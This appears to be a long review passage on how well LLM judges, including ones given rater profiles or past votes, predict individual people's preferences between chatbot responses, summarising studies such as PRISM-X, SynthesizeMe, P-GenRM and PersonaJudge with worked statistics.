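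Rao and Callison-Burch found similar results for ratings of single responses. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, a predictor that gave every reply the same ratings matched 60.0% of human ratings. JEV and the three LLM judges matched between 39.2% and 54.6%. Perplexity's Decider reached 63.1%, but its training data included HelpSteer2's ratings. On a set of long answers to questions, a predictor that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1% of ratings, and none of the judges did significantly better.

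For votes, the equivalent information is which AI models wrote the two responses. A leaderboard can be used to predict that the higher-ranked model will win, but this prediction is the same for every prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that takes a prompt and outputs a strength for each of 130 AI models on that prompt. The difference between two models' strengths gives the probability that a voter will prefer one model's response to the other's, without either response being generated.

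They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and tested it on 41,507 others. The ordinary leaderboard's log loss was only slightly lower than a coin flip's, which fits Fradkin and colleagues' finding that model identity alone helps prediction very little. Adding the prompt lowered log loss further, by several times the leaderboard's improvement over the coin flip.

The predictions also worked on new votes. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues used several versions of the system to choose a model to answer each Arena prompt. The best version scored 25 points higher than the strongest single model it could choose, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes between the two. It tended to send math prompts to OpenAI's o1 and creative prompts to a Gemini model.

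Fradkin and colleagues had less success choosing a model from the prompt alone. In their simulation, the choices won only 50% of the time against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had fewer than 5,000 prompts to learn from, which may partly explain this. The quality of a model's responses also varies a lot. Differences between models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, so a predictor that doesn't read the responses misses most of it.

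These predictors also don't work for a model that has no votes yet, which is often the model a developer wants to test. An LLM judge can compare its responses immediately.

### Why a judge needs several baselines

Each simple predictor tests a different explanation for a judge's success. A constant label shows how much of that success comes from the mix of labels. If a dataset has several votes from each rater, the constant can differ between raters. The length rule and a weighted sum show how much comes from style. Predictors based on model identity and the prompt show how much comes from some models being better than others, overall or at certain tasks.

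The agreement rates alone aren't enough, because two judges can have the same rate for different reasons. Suppose the longer response wins 62 of 100 votes:

| Predictor | Correct when the longer response won (62 votes) | Correct when the shorter response won (38 votes) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the longer response | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Judge 1 | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Judge 2 | 45 | 25 | 70 |

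Judge 1 agrees with only 39% of the votes that went to the shorter response, which is worse than guessing. Judge 2 agrees with 66% of them, so it must be using something other than length. A developer who already has the length rule would learn more from Judge 2.

With more features, the developer can fit a logistic regression on the features and model names using some of the votes, then add the judge's probability as another input. If log loss on held-out votes falls clearly, the judge's probability adds information that the simple predictors lack. If it doesn't, the developer can use the fixed-feature metric for those votes, which takes less compute.

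## Judges given a description of the rater

An ordinary LLM judge is given no information about the rater, so it predicts the same vote for everyone. The simplest way to personalise it is to put a description of the rater in the prompt and ask which response this person would choose. The description can be a list of facts, such as age, country and occupation, or the rater's own account of what they value and how they want an AI model to behave.

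Suppose a new rater sees the leap-year comparison, and their profile reads "34, nurse, lives in Kenya. I want short answers." A judge that would otherwise pick the long answer now has a good reason to pick the short one. Without the last sentence, the profile gives almost no evidence of which answer the rater would prefer, but the judge will still give a verdict, perhaps based on a stereotype about nurses or Kenyans.

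A description therefore helps only if raters have different and lasting tastes, the description contains information about those tastes, and the judge draws the right conclusion from it.

### Whether raters' tastes differ and last

There is reasonable evidence that tastes differ, such as Chen and colleagues' results on people who ask for short answers, but less on how much they differ. *PRISM-X* adds evidence that people's preferences last. Its researchers contacted 530 of the PRISM participants again after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences. But agreeing with one's own words is easy, and 47% chose to edit them, mostly in small ways. People's stated preferences also predict their choices only loosely, so their votes may be less stable than their statements.

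### The first careful test

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested whether judges could predict real people's choices from their profiles. Of its four datasets, only PRISM involves a choice between two models' responses. From PRISM, they took the first 1,000 opening prompts, dropped refusals, and treated two responses as tied if their ratings were within 10 points of each other. The profile listed nine facts about the person, such as age, education, country and religion. In the results below, the judge had to choose between two options, so guessing would score 50%.

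| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which of two Reddit responses the person wrote | 94.6% | 79.6% |
| PRISM | Which of two model responses the person rated higher | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | The person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% | 56.9% |
| Empathic Conversations | Which of two reactions to a news article the person wrote | 59.1% | 52.9% |

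GPT-4 had the highest average of the four judges tested, at 72.5%. Its average falls to 65.1% without the Reddit task. Dong and colleagues doubt that this task measures personalisation, because one response often reveals a fact in the profile.

They attribute much of the low accuracy to persona sparsity, their term for descriptions that contain too little information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting which drinks they like. The news articles in Empathic Conversations are mostly upsetting, so people with very different profiles write similar reactions.

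### What the profile contributed

An accuracy of 72.8% on PRISM doesn't show that the profile helped, because a judge can often pick the preferred response without knowing who the rater is. Dong and colleagues also ran the test with no profile and with shortened ones. These are the results, combining the comparisons on which GPT-4 was certain and uncertain:

| What the judge knew about the person | PRISM | OpinionQA |
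|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5% | 57.5% |
| Religion only | 72.7% | 58.8% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Full profile | 72.7% | 63.4% |

(The paper labels the no-profile test as Command R+, another of the four judges. The figures it gives beside them for the full profile are GPT-4's, so the label is probably a mistake.)

On OpinionQA, accuracy rises as the profile grows, which makes sense because the full profile includes political party and ideology, and these are closely related to many survey answers. On PRISM, religion alone worked as well as all nine facts, although Dong and colleagues had picked it as the least important. Religion is unlikely to tell a judge everything that a profile can about a rater's taste in chatbot responses, so the gain of four points over no profile may come from the change in the prompt, which could make GPT-4 judge more carefully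 whatever the profile contains. The PRISM results may also be partly due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

Dong and colleagues didn't test whether accuracy would stay at 72.7% if the judge were given a different participant's profile. If it did, the judge would not be using the information about the rater. They note that the two PRISM responses often differ so much in quality that the choice is obvious whoever the rater is.

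Facts about a rater's background also seem to be a poor substitute for evidence of their taste. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which demographic labels predicted a rater's judgments less well than the rater's own values or past judgments did.

### Asking the judge how certain it is

To address thin descriptions, Dong and colleagues have the judge state its certainty from 1 to 100. Their prompt bases the number on the profile, so a high number should mean that the profile contains direct evidence for the choice. They set the threshold for high certainty at 80.

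| Judge | PRISM, high certainty | PRISM, the rest | OpinionQA, high certainty | OpinionQA, the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.8% of 120 | 70.3% of 871 | 80.4% of 480 | 60.2% of 2,535 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.3% of 758 | 62.5% of 240 | 70.6% of 1,366 | 56.6% of 1,640 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3% of 773 | 59.9% of 227 | 56.8% of 2,890 | 57.8% of 102 |

GPT-4's stated certainty helped predict whether its verdict was correct. GPT-3.5 reported high certainty on nearly every survey question and was right no more often on those than on the rest. A developer who keeps only GPT-4's high-certainty verdicts on PRISM gets 91% accuracy, but has no usable verdict on 88% of the comparisons.

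High certainty also doesn't show that the profile was useful. Given only a PRISM participant's religion, GPT-4 reported high certainty on 92 comparisons and was right on 88% of them. Most of that certainty must have come from one response being clearly better, even though the prompt instructed GPT-4 to judge by the profile. On OpinionQA, where there is no better or worse answer, cutting the profile to religion reduced high-certainty verdicts from 480 to 10. When predicting votes between responses, high stated certainty mainly identifies easy comparisons, where personal information matters least.

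### Strangers with the same profile

A judge could fail because the profile contains too little information or because the judge uses it badly. To help distinguish these causes, Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the OpinionQA profiles and questions to people recruited online. Three people predicted each answer, using the same instructions as the model.

GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, individual people 59.6%, and the majority vote of the three people 63.3%. Since people did little or no better than GPT-4, the profiles probably cause most of the difficulty. But people and models may instead misread the profiles equally badly.

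The paper also reports that GPT-4 did better than people on high-certainty cases, scoring 79.2% against their 71.4%. But GPT-4's score comes from 48 cases and the human score from a different set of 42. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about nine points, so it is too little evidence to call GPT-4 the better judge.

### Whether the judge draws the right conclusion

Occhipinti and colleagues tested how well judges use demographic profiles, with 23 open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five points with the ratings that people from the group in the profile had given. They measured the match as

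similarity = 1 − ¼ × (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|)

where Pₖ is the model's total probability for points 1 to k, and Qₖ is the share of people who chose those points. A perfect match scores 1.

One example is a comment attacking politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four women and four men rated how offensive it was, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model predicted their ratings.

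| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama told the rater is a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama told the rater is a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama with no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The profile raised the similarity for men from 0.76 to 0.91, but for women only from 0.64 to 0.67. The model treated the women as nearly unanimous, although they disagreed with each other. Four people are too few to show what women in general think, but the example shows how a profile can lead a model to replace a range of opinions with one stereotyped opinion.

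Across the 43,402 human ratings, profiles made little difference on average to models trained to follow instructions, but they moved predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness, and naming two attributes made it worse. Without a profile, the models already matched White, college-educated raters best. A developer who adds demographic profiles to represent minority raters better could therefore represent them worse. These are ratings of single texts, so the size of the effect may differ for votes between two responses.

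The way a prompt conveys a fact about a person can also affect a model's output. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six common ways of indicating who a user is, including the user's name and an explicit statement, in seven models on writing and advice tasks. The cues had broadly similar effects, but responses varied enough between them to change conclusions about how models treat different groups. If a judge is equally sensitive, its verdict will depend partly on how the developer phrased the rater's profile.

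With a longer profile, the judge also has to work out which parts matter. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted attributes of real users from their chat histories and paired them with new prompts. Three people and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then decided whether each attribute should affect the response. People said yes for about 20% of the pairs and the models for 40% to 60%. The models agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.60) much more than with people (0.30), so a panel of models would also tend to count too many attributes as relevant. In one case, a small Qwen model decided that a user's creativity should affect the answer to a factual question about music theory. A judge that made the same mistake would let irrelevant parts of a profile change its verdicts.

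### PRISM-X: 530 people and their simulated counterparts

*PRISM-X*, from May 2026, is a larger test of whether a judge with a profile can stand in for a particular person. The 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, each compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model trained further on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants
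- the same model trained further on those preferences with a learned component for each participant
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt

Participants talked to all four models side by side in four conversations. One was on a topic of their choice, and the others were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. After each conversation they ranked the models, then rated them from 0 to 100.

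The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, a description of their values and their statement of how AI should behave, much more than Dong and colleagues' profiles contained. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The comparison covers 1,855 sets of four conversations.

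| Predictor of the participant's ranking | Favorite model correct | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 78.5% |

(The last column converts the reported values of Kendall's tau, which are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.57. Ties count as half right.)

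The last row is the human self-consistency baseline, which measures how well people's ratings match the rankings they had just given. Participants could remember their rankings, which probably raised the baseline somewhat. GPT-4o's 61% is still well below it and not far above guessing.

GPT-4o got fewer pairs right here than GPT-4 did in Dong and colleagues' PRISM test, despite the richer profiles. The most likely reason is that the responses were closer in quality. The original PRISM responses came from 21 models, and Dong and colleagues dropped near-ties. Here, all four models were versions of Llama. When neither response is clearly better, the judge has to rely more on the rater's profile.

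Position bias also hurt the simulation. The order was random, so each position should hold the favorite 25% of the time, and participants' favorites were close to this, at 23% to 29% per position. When GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, it ranked the first model highest 33.8% of the time and the last model highest 15.0% of the time. After its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%, although its prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Averaging over several orders might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

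GPT-4o's own conversations were also poor imitations of the participants'. It chose general policy debates such as universal basic income, while participants also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. It often repeated phrases from the profile, which participants rarely did. It therefore ranked the models on conversations that the participant would probably not have had.

The simulation did much better at ranking the four models overall. Across all participants, the models' estimated strengths correlated at 0.99 with the human results when GPT-4o read the real conversations, and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. As with other judges that are often wrong about single votes, many of the errors cancelled out. But four models make an easy test, since two were clearly more popular than the others. In the version with the 0.99 correlation, GPT-4o put the top two in the wrong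 order.

A judge could also get the overall ranking right without any profile. GPT-4o favored longer, more specific and more flattering responses about as much as people did, and those general preferences may explain most of its success. Every simulated ranking used a profile, so *PRISM-X* can't show how much the profiles added. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and *PRISM-X* describes its setup as common but fairly simple, so newer judges may do better.

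### Training a model on one person's preferences

*PRISM-X* separately compared four models at writing responses. When participants saw one response from each model, they chose the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on pooled preferences 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the model with a description in its prompt 17.7%. After the full conversations, the individually trained model beat the pooled one in only 51% of pairs, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Its average rating was 1.5 points higher on the 100-point scale.

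Most of the gain thus came from training on many people's preferences, and adapting to the individual added little. This doesn't show how much personal information would help a judge, which only has to recognise the response a person prefers, not write it. Descriptions in the prompt did poorly partly because the models given them wrote the shortest responses.

### Preferred responses and responses that look personalised

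Many evaluations of personalised chatbots ask the judge how well a response is personalised to a user, rather than which response the user would choose. A response that begins "As a busy nurse in Kenya, you'll appreciate this" looks personalised but may irritate the nurse.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, showed that a judge can easily mistake the appearance of personalisation for real personalisation. They told a Qwen model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses to 100 prompts on a ten-point scale. Without a user profile, it gave ordinary responses an average personalisation score of 1.90 and the falsely personalised ones 8.89, while its average score for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. Giving the judge a profile reduced the effect, but the falsely personalised responses still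 gained 0.6 points when the profile was a list of attributes and about one point when it was a written persona.

The judge's personalisation scores also reflected general response quality. Ordinary responses from a much smaller Qwen model scored 16% to 30% lower on personalisation than the larger model's, though neither model had any information about the user.

Zhang and colleagues compared how LLM judges and people rated personalised responses. Five models each wrote a generic response and a personalised one based only on attributes that most of the human annotators had considered relevant. Three people scored which response was better given each attribute, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic one) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). In 54.6% of cases, the personalised response was no better than the generic one. The average human score was 3.18, barely above the neutral 3, while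 the same five models, acting as judges, averaged between 3.41 and 4.02.

Several of the open models gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a user's attributes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored such responses 0.39 points lower. People were almost indifferent to these mentions, so a judge can overrate or underrate them, depending on the model.

The judges' scores correlated at only 0.11 to 0.38 with the average of three people's scores. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because the three people's scores correlated with each other at just 0.33 on average. These people were also outsiders imagining what a user would want. The users themselves might have valued the personalised responses more, or found them more intrusive.

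In *PRISM-X*, users judged the responses themselves, and in 79.4% of cases the one they liked best was also the one that felt most personalised. But people may call a response personalised because they like it, and a judge that looks for mentions of the profile would miss this.

Spohn and colleagues propose a way to stop a judge's general tastes from inflating personalisation scores. The judge rates narrow traits, such as how persuasive or casual a response is, and the evaluation multiplies each rating by how much a simulated user wants that trait:

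score = w₁ × J₁ + w₂ × J₂ + … + w₁₀ × J₁₀

J is the judge's rating of a trait, and the weight w is positive if the user wants the trait and negative if the user wants its opposite. The evaluation assigns these wishes at random, so each weight averages zero. A judge that overrates persuasiveness by two points raises the score for users who want persuasive responses and lowers it equally for those who don't. A chatbot that ignores the user therefore scores zero on average, however biased the judge is. A positive average means the chatbot has inferred something about the users' wishes. Because those wishes are artificial, the average can't show whether real people would choose the personalised response.

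## Judges given the rater's past choices

A rater's last ten votes may show whether they prefer short or long answers, which a profile such as "34, nurse, lives in Kenya" does not. If the rater picked the shorter response in nine of those votes, a judge has good reason to predict a vote for the one-line leap-year answer.

A single vote is hard to interpret, though. A vote for the long leap-year answer could come from a taste for detail, a taste for tables or a failure to notice the mistake. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem preference attribution. A few votes also reveal little, because N votes between two responses can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of rater, as *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Five votes can separate at most 32 kinds, and fewer if some votes are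 careless.

### Three ways to use earlier votes

The simplest way to give a judge the rater's past choices is to copy some of the rater's earlier comparisons and votes into the prompt. This requires no training, but the judge has to infer what the choices have in common, and long responses quickly fill the prompt.

A developer can instead have a language model read the votes and write a profile, such as "prefers direct answers and dislikes long introductions". The profile is short, and the rater can read and correct it. But it leaves out anything the model missed, and the model may infer the wrong reason for a vote.

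Another option is to turn the votes into a vector, a list of numbers that changes how a reward model scores responses. One such method, PAL, learns a few typical raters, called prototypes, and treats each real rater as a mixture of them. With two prototypes,

score for this rater = w₁ × score for prototype 1 + w₂ × score for prototype 2

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Suppose prototype 1 likes short answers and gives the one-line leap-year answer 2.0 and the long one 0.5, while prototype 2 gives them 0.5 and 1.5. For a rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the short answer scores 1.7 and the long one 0.7, so the short answer has a 73% chance of winning the vote. With the weights reversed, its chance is 38%.

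Two related methods don't use prototypes. VPL uses a neural network to compress a rater's votes into a vector, which the reward model takes as input with each response. GPO turns each earlier comparison into numbers and trains a small network to predict the next vote from them. All three methods need votes from many raters for training, and nobody can tell what a rater likes by looking at the numbers.

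### SynthesizeMe step by step

SynthesizeMe combines an inferred profile with demonstrations. It uses the first half of a rater's votes to form guesses, the next fifth to check them and the rest as a test. It then works as follows:

1. **Guess reasons.** The judge sees one of the early comparisons without the vote. It speculates about what the rater might like, then predicts the vote. The software discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong.
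2. **Keep the reasons that predict.** The software repeats this ten times with different random selections of comparisons. It keeps the set of reasons that best helps the judge predict the votes reserved for checking.
3. **Write a persona.** A language model turns the surviving reasons and votes into a short description of the rater.
4. **Select examples.** With the persona in the prompt, the judge goes through the early comparisons again, in ten more trials. The software keeps the set of correctly predicted comparisons that works best on the checking votes, and these become the demonstrations.

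The check is weak for a rater with few votes. The typical Arena user in the test had seven, which leaves one or two for checking. With two checking votes, a useless set of reasons has a 25% chance of predicting both, and if ten useless sets make independent predictions, there is a 94% chance that at least one predicts both. PRISM participants typically had 22 comparisons, which leaves about four for checking and lowers the chance that at least one of the ten sets predicts every checking vote to 48%.

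### What SynthesizeMe gained

These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the main test, with 95% margins of error. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the judge received | Arena users | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 54.4% ± 1.2 |
| Demographic facts | not available | 53.9% ± 1.2 |
| Running notes on the rater's earlier conversations | 57.6% ± 4.1 | 54.2% ± 1.2 |
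| Persona only | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 53.8% ± 1.3 |
| Selected demonstrations only | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.8% ± 1.3 |
| Persona and demonstrations | 62.0% ± 4.0 | 57.0% ± 1.3 |

The best setting gained 5.3 points on Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The paper's headline gain of 4.4 points on Arena is measured against the running notes. The PRISM gain is clearly larger than the margins. The Arena gain is less certain, and its margins may be too narrow. The percentages fit a test that counts each of 284 comparisons twice, probably once in each order, and two verdicts on the same comparison aren't independent.

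Only the demonstrations helped this model. The persona alone did slightly worse than no information, and adding it to the demonstrations didn't help. A separate check by Ryan and colleagues suggests why. They had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each PRISM persona strongly matched its owner's own statement of what they wanted from an AI model. It found a match for 56% of the 70-billion-parameter model's personas, but also for 46% to 47% of personas paired with a random participant. Many of the personas must therefore be general enough to fit almost anyone.

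The pattern differed for smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Arena rose from 53.7% to 61.6% when it was given both a persona and demonstrations, but a larger model had helped write the instruction for creating personas. With Llama 3.2 3B, demographic facts worked better on PRISM (55.0%) than any version of SynthesizeMe (at most 52.2%). Votes are therefore more useful than demographics only if the judge can interpret them.

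Stronger judges may also gain less. SynthesizeMe raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Arena from 59.9% to 61.8%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained its newer models on Arena's public votes, which would help the judge even without the rater's past choices. On PRISM, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.3 points.

On Arena, each additional past vote raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 0.8 points, up to the test's limit of 15 votes. PRISM showed no such trend, probably because much of a participant's history there comes from a few conversations.

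### Why these scores are close to 50%

An ordinary judge's 56.7% agreement is well below the 70% or more reported in other studies without ties. Most of the difference probably comes from how Ryan and colleagues selected the comparisons for their test set, PersonalRewardBench.

Ryan and colleagues started with 33,000 Arena comparisons and kept the 10,092 from users with at least five. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove prompts on which reasonable people would be unlikely to disagree, such as sorting a list of numbers, which left 3,927 comparisons. Five LLM judges voted on each of these in both orders, and dropping the ones on which all five agreed left 1,338 comparisons from 131 users. PRISM shrank by a smaller proportion, from 68,371 comparisons to 16,705.

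The last step pushes ordinary judges' accuracy towards 50%. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 comparisons. The filter removes the 50 on which its five judges agree, and our judge is right on 42 of those. It is then right on only 28 of the remaining 50, or 56%. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the five filtering judges, so the filter removed many comparisons that it would have got right.

Keeping the disputed comparisons makes sense for testing personalisation, but the gain on ordinary traffic would be smaller. If the rater's votes made no difference on the comparisons that the last step removed, the 5.3-point gain on the remaining 1,338 would be about 1.8 points on all 3,927.

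### Pooled votes against personal votes

Ryan and colleagues also trained a reward model on everyone's votes together, with no information about who cast them. The 70-billion-parameter model matched 71.5% (± 5.1) of the Arena votes and 63.5% (± 1.7) of the PRISM votes, well above the best personalised judge. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas and demonstrations to its input changed these scores by less than a percentage point.

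Part of the pooled model's lead comes from the test's design. The filter removed comparisons that were easy for prompted judges, which lowers their scores more than those of a reward model that makes different mistakes. The pooled model also had far more data than the vector methods. It trained on the unfiltered votes, about 23,000 for Arena, while the benchmark's own training group contains only 23 Arena users. The comparison doesn't show that personal information is useless, but a developer with thousands of votes from the same kind of users should train on all the votes before trying to personalise.

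*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on this benchmark so far. P-GenRM is a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before it gives a score. For each new prompt, it reads some of the rater's earlier votes, describes what the rater probably wants, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores both responses against them. The description can change with the prompt, since the same person may want a short answer while driving and a more expressive one at home.

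The model first learned to imitate assessments by OpenAI's o3. It then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 0.5 × coverage of the user's stated preferences + 1 × correct prediction

where another model judged the coverage on a scale from 0 to 1. A final stage used a growing share of difficult comparisons. To make a prediction more stable, P-GenRM can also write several assessments and average their scores, and it can add the average score from assessments that use the histories of similar raters.

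The P-GenRM paper repeats several of Ryan and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 models:

| Predictor | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the rater | 56.4% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 63.1% | 54.7% | 58.2% |
| VPL (learned vector) | 58.1% | 59.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| Reward model trained on pooled votes | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
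| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own assessments and 8 from similar raters | 75.9% | not tested | 68.1% | not tested |

A single P-GenRM assessment beats the pooled model by 2.1 to 5.5 points. For these two predictors, the standard errors over five runs are about two points on Arena and 0.5 to 0.9 points on PRISM. The lead is therefore fairly reliable on PRISM and for the smaller model on Arena, but not for the larger model on Arena. These standard errors may also understate the uncertainty, because they don't necessarily account for which few users happened to be in the Arena test.

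P-GenRM's training differs from the pooled model's in many ways, so personal information may not explain its whole lead, but one result suggests that this information matters. When P-GenRM used only the histories of eight similar raters, its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, below the pooled reward model on both. Some of that drop could come from giving the model an input it hadn't trained on, but its accuracy would not have dropped at all if it ignored the history.

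Zhang and colleagues also compared kinds of personal information directly, with o3 as the judge on a sample of PRISM. It scored 62.4% with no information, 63.3% with demographics, 64.0% after inferring a persona and 64.2% with the participant's own statement of how the AI should behave. Combining the persona, the statement and the participant's importance ratings raised the score to 66.2%. The paper gives no error margins for these figures, and the differences between single sources are too small to rank them. Still, an inferred persona seems to add something to what people say about themselves.

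### PersonaJudge: votes with reasons attached

The votes in these tests come without reasons, so a judge has to guess the reasons. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied software ratings, asked raters to explain their choices. The raters were 32 professional annotators who compared pairs of replies from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Twenty-one judged helpfulness and 21 judged harmlessness, including ten who did both. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, choosing A, B or neutral, for a total of 4,200 votes. Three annotators judged each pair.

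Software logged the annotators' clicks, scrolling and pauses while they voted. The annotators later watched a replay of each session and explained their thinking aloud. The vote took just under a minute per pair, and the explanation took about five minutes.

He and colleagues drew demonstrations from 40 of each annotator's votes and tested the judge on the other 60. The judge first decided whether the person had a preference and, if so, which reply they preferred. The team tried four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) with one, two, four or eight demonstrations and four kinds of content, making 64 settings. These are averages over models and numbers of demonstrations. Guessing among the three labels would score 33%.

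| What the demonstrations contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Votes | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Votes and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Votes and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Votes, logs and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasons raised accuracy on both tasks, and interface logs lowered it with or without the reasons. The logs were raw lists of events, such as mouse movements with coordinates. A summary like "read the second reply twice" might work better. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations up to four and then levelled off.

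He et al. recommend using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight demonstrations and spoken reasons. This setting raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness (p = 0.046) and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness (p = 0.008). A rater would need about 45 minutes to vote on eight pairs and explain the votes.

The 9.9-point gain on harmlessness is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the best of 64 settings. After correction for the number of settings tested, only three settings on harmlessness and none on helpfulness were significantly better than the same model without demonstrations. The evidence that spoken reasons help on average is much stronger than the evidence for any single setting.

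Most of the benefit also went to raters whom the ordinary judge predicted badly. Averaged over all kinds and numbers of demonstrations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose for nine of the 21 harmlessness raters and fell for twelve. It had started below 50% for all nine, and for one it rose from 18% to 63%. Neutral votes probably explain much of this. People voted neutral on 43.9% of the harmlessness pairs, while Claude did so on 1.8% without demonstrations and 15.5% with them. The judge can learn from a few demonstrations to answer "neutral" more often without learning anything else about a rater's tastes.

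### What counts as real personalisation

A judge can improve after seeing a rater's examples without learning anything about that rater, so He and colleagues compared it with several alternatives.

**Examples from other raters.** If other raters' examples helped as much as the rater's own, the judge would be learning the task rather than the person's preferences. On the same pairs, the judge scored 47.7% on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness with the rater's own examples, 2.8 and 4.4 points higher than with examples from other raters. Both differences were statistically significant, and the rater's own examples worked better for 15 of 21 raters on harmlessness and 20 of 21 on helpfulness.

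On harmlessness, the advantage grew from zero with one demonstration to about four points with eight, as expected if the judge were gradually learning about the rater. On helpfulness, it was already four points with one demonstration and barely grew. The software skipped the first question for two helpfulness raters because they almost never voted neutral. This gave the judge information about them that wasn't in the demonstrations, which may partly explain the helpfulness result.

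**The rater's most frequent label.** A much simpler personalised predictor ignores the responses and always gives the label the rater uses most. Averaged over all 64 settings, the judge was 1.9 points worse than this predictor on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The recommended setting beat the predictor by eight to nine points on both tasks, but this lead has the same problem as before, because the setting was chosen as the best of 64.

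The design made this baseline harder to beat. For the first question, the software balanced the demonstrations between neutral votes and preferences where it could, so they didn't show the judge how often the rater voted neutral. That rate is useful information, and it seems to persist across tasks. For the ten people who did both tasks, the correlation between their two rates was 0.73. A developer could calculate a rater's rate and put it in the prompt.

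Raters disagreed with the majority label on 20.2% of harmlessness votes and 23.3% of helpfulness votes. PersonaJudge predicted 36.7% and 36.0% of these votes correctly, while a predictor that always gives the majority label would get them all wrong. He et al. treat this as evidence that PersonaJudge captures individual taste, but a random guess among three labels would be right 33% of the time. When raters agreed with the majority, PersonaJudge was right on about 52% of harmlessness votes and 58% of helpfulness votes.

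He and colleagues also found that when both the rater and the judge disagreed with the majority, they chose the same label 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is somewhat better evidence, but a judge without the rater's examples might also exceed 50%. If the majority voted neutral and a rater preferred one reply, that reply was probably slightly better, and such a judge could pick it too. Running the judge on the same votes with another rater's examples would show how much of the result depends on the rater's own.

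The check with other raters' examples gives the clearest evidence of real personalisation of these checks. Its estimate of the effect is three to four points, much less than the headline gain of 9.9.

### Why the missing repeat test matters

He and colleagues didn't ask anyone to vote again on the same pairs after a delay, which they list as a limitation. Without repeat votes, we can't tell whether 58.1% is close to the best a judge could do.

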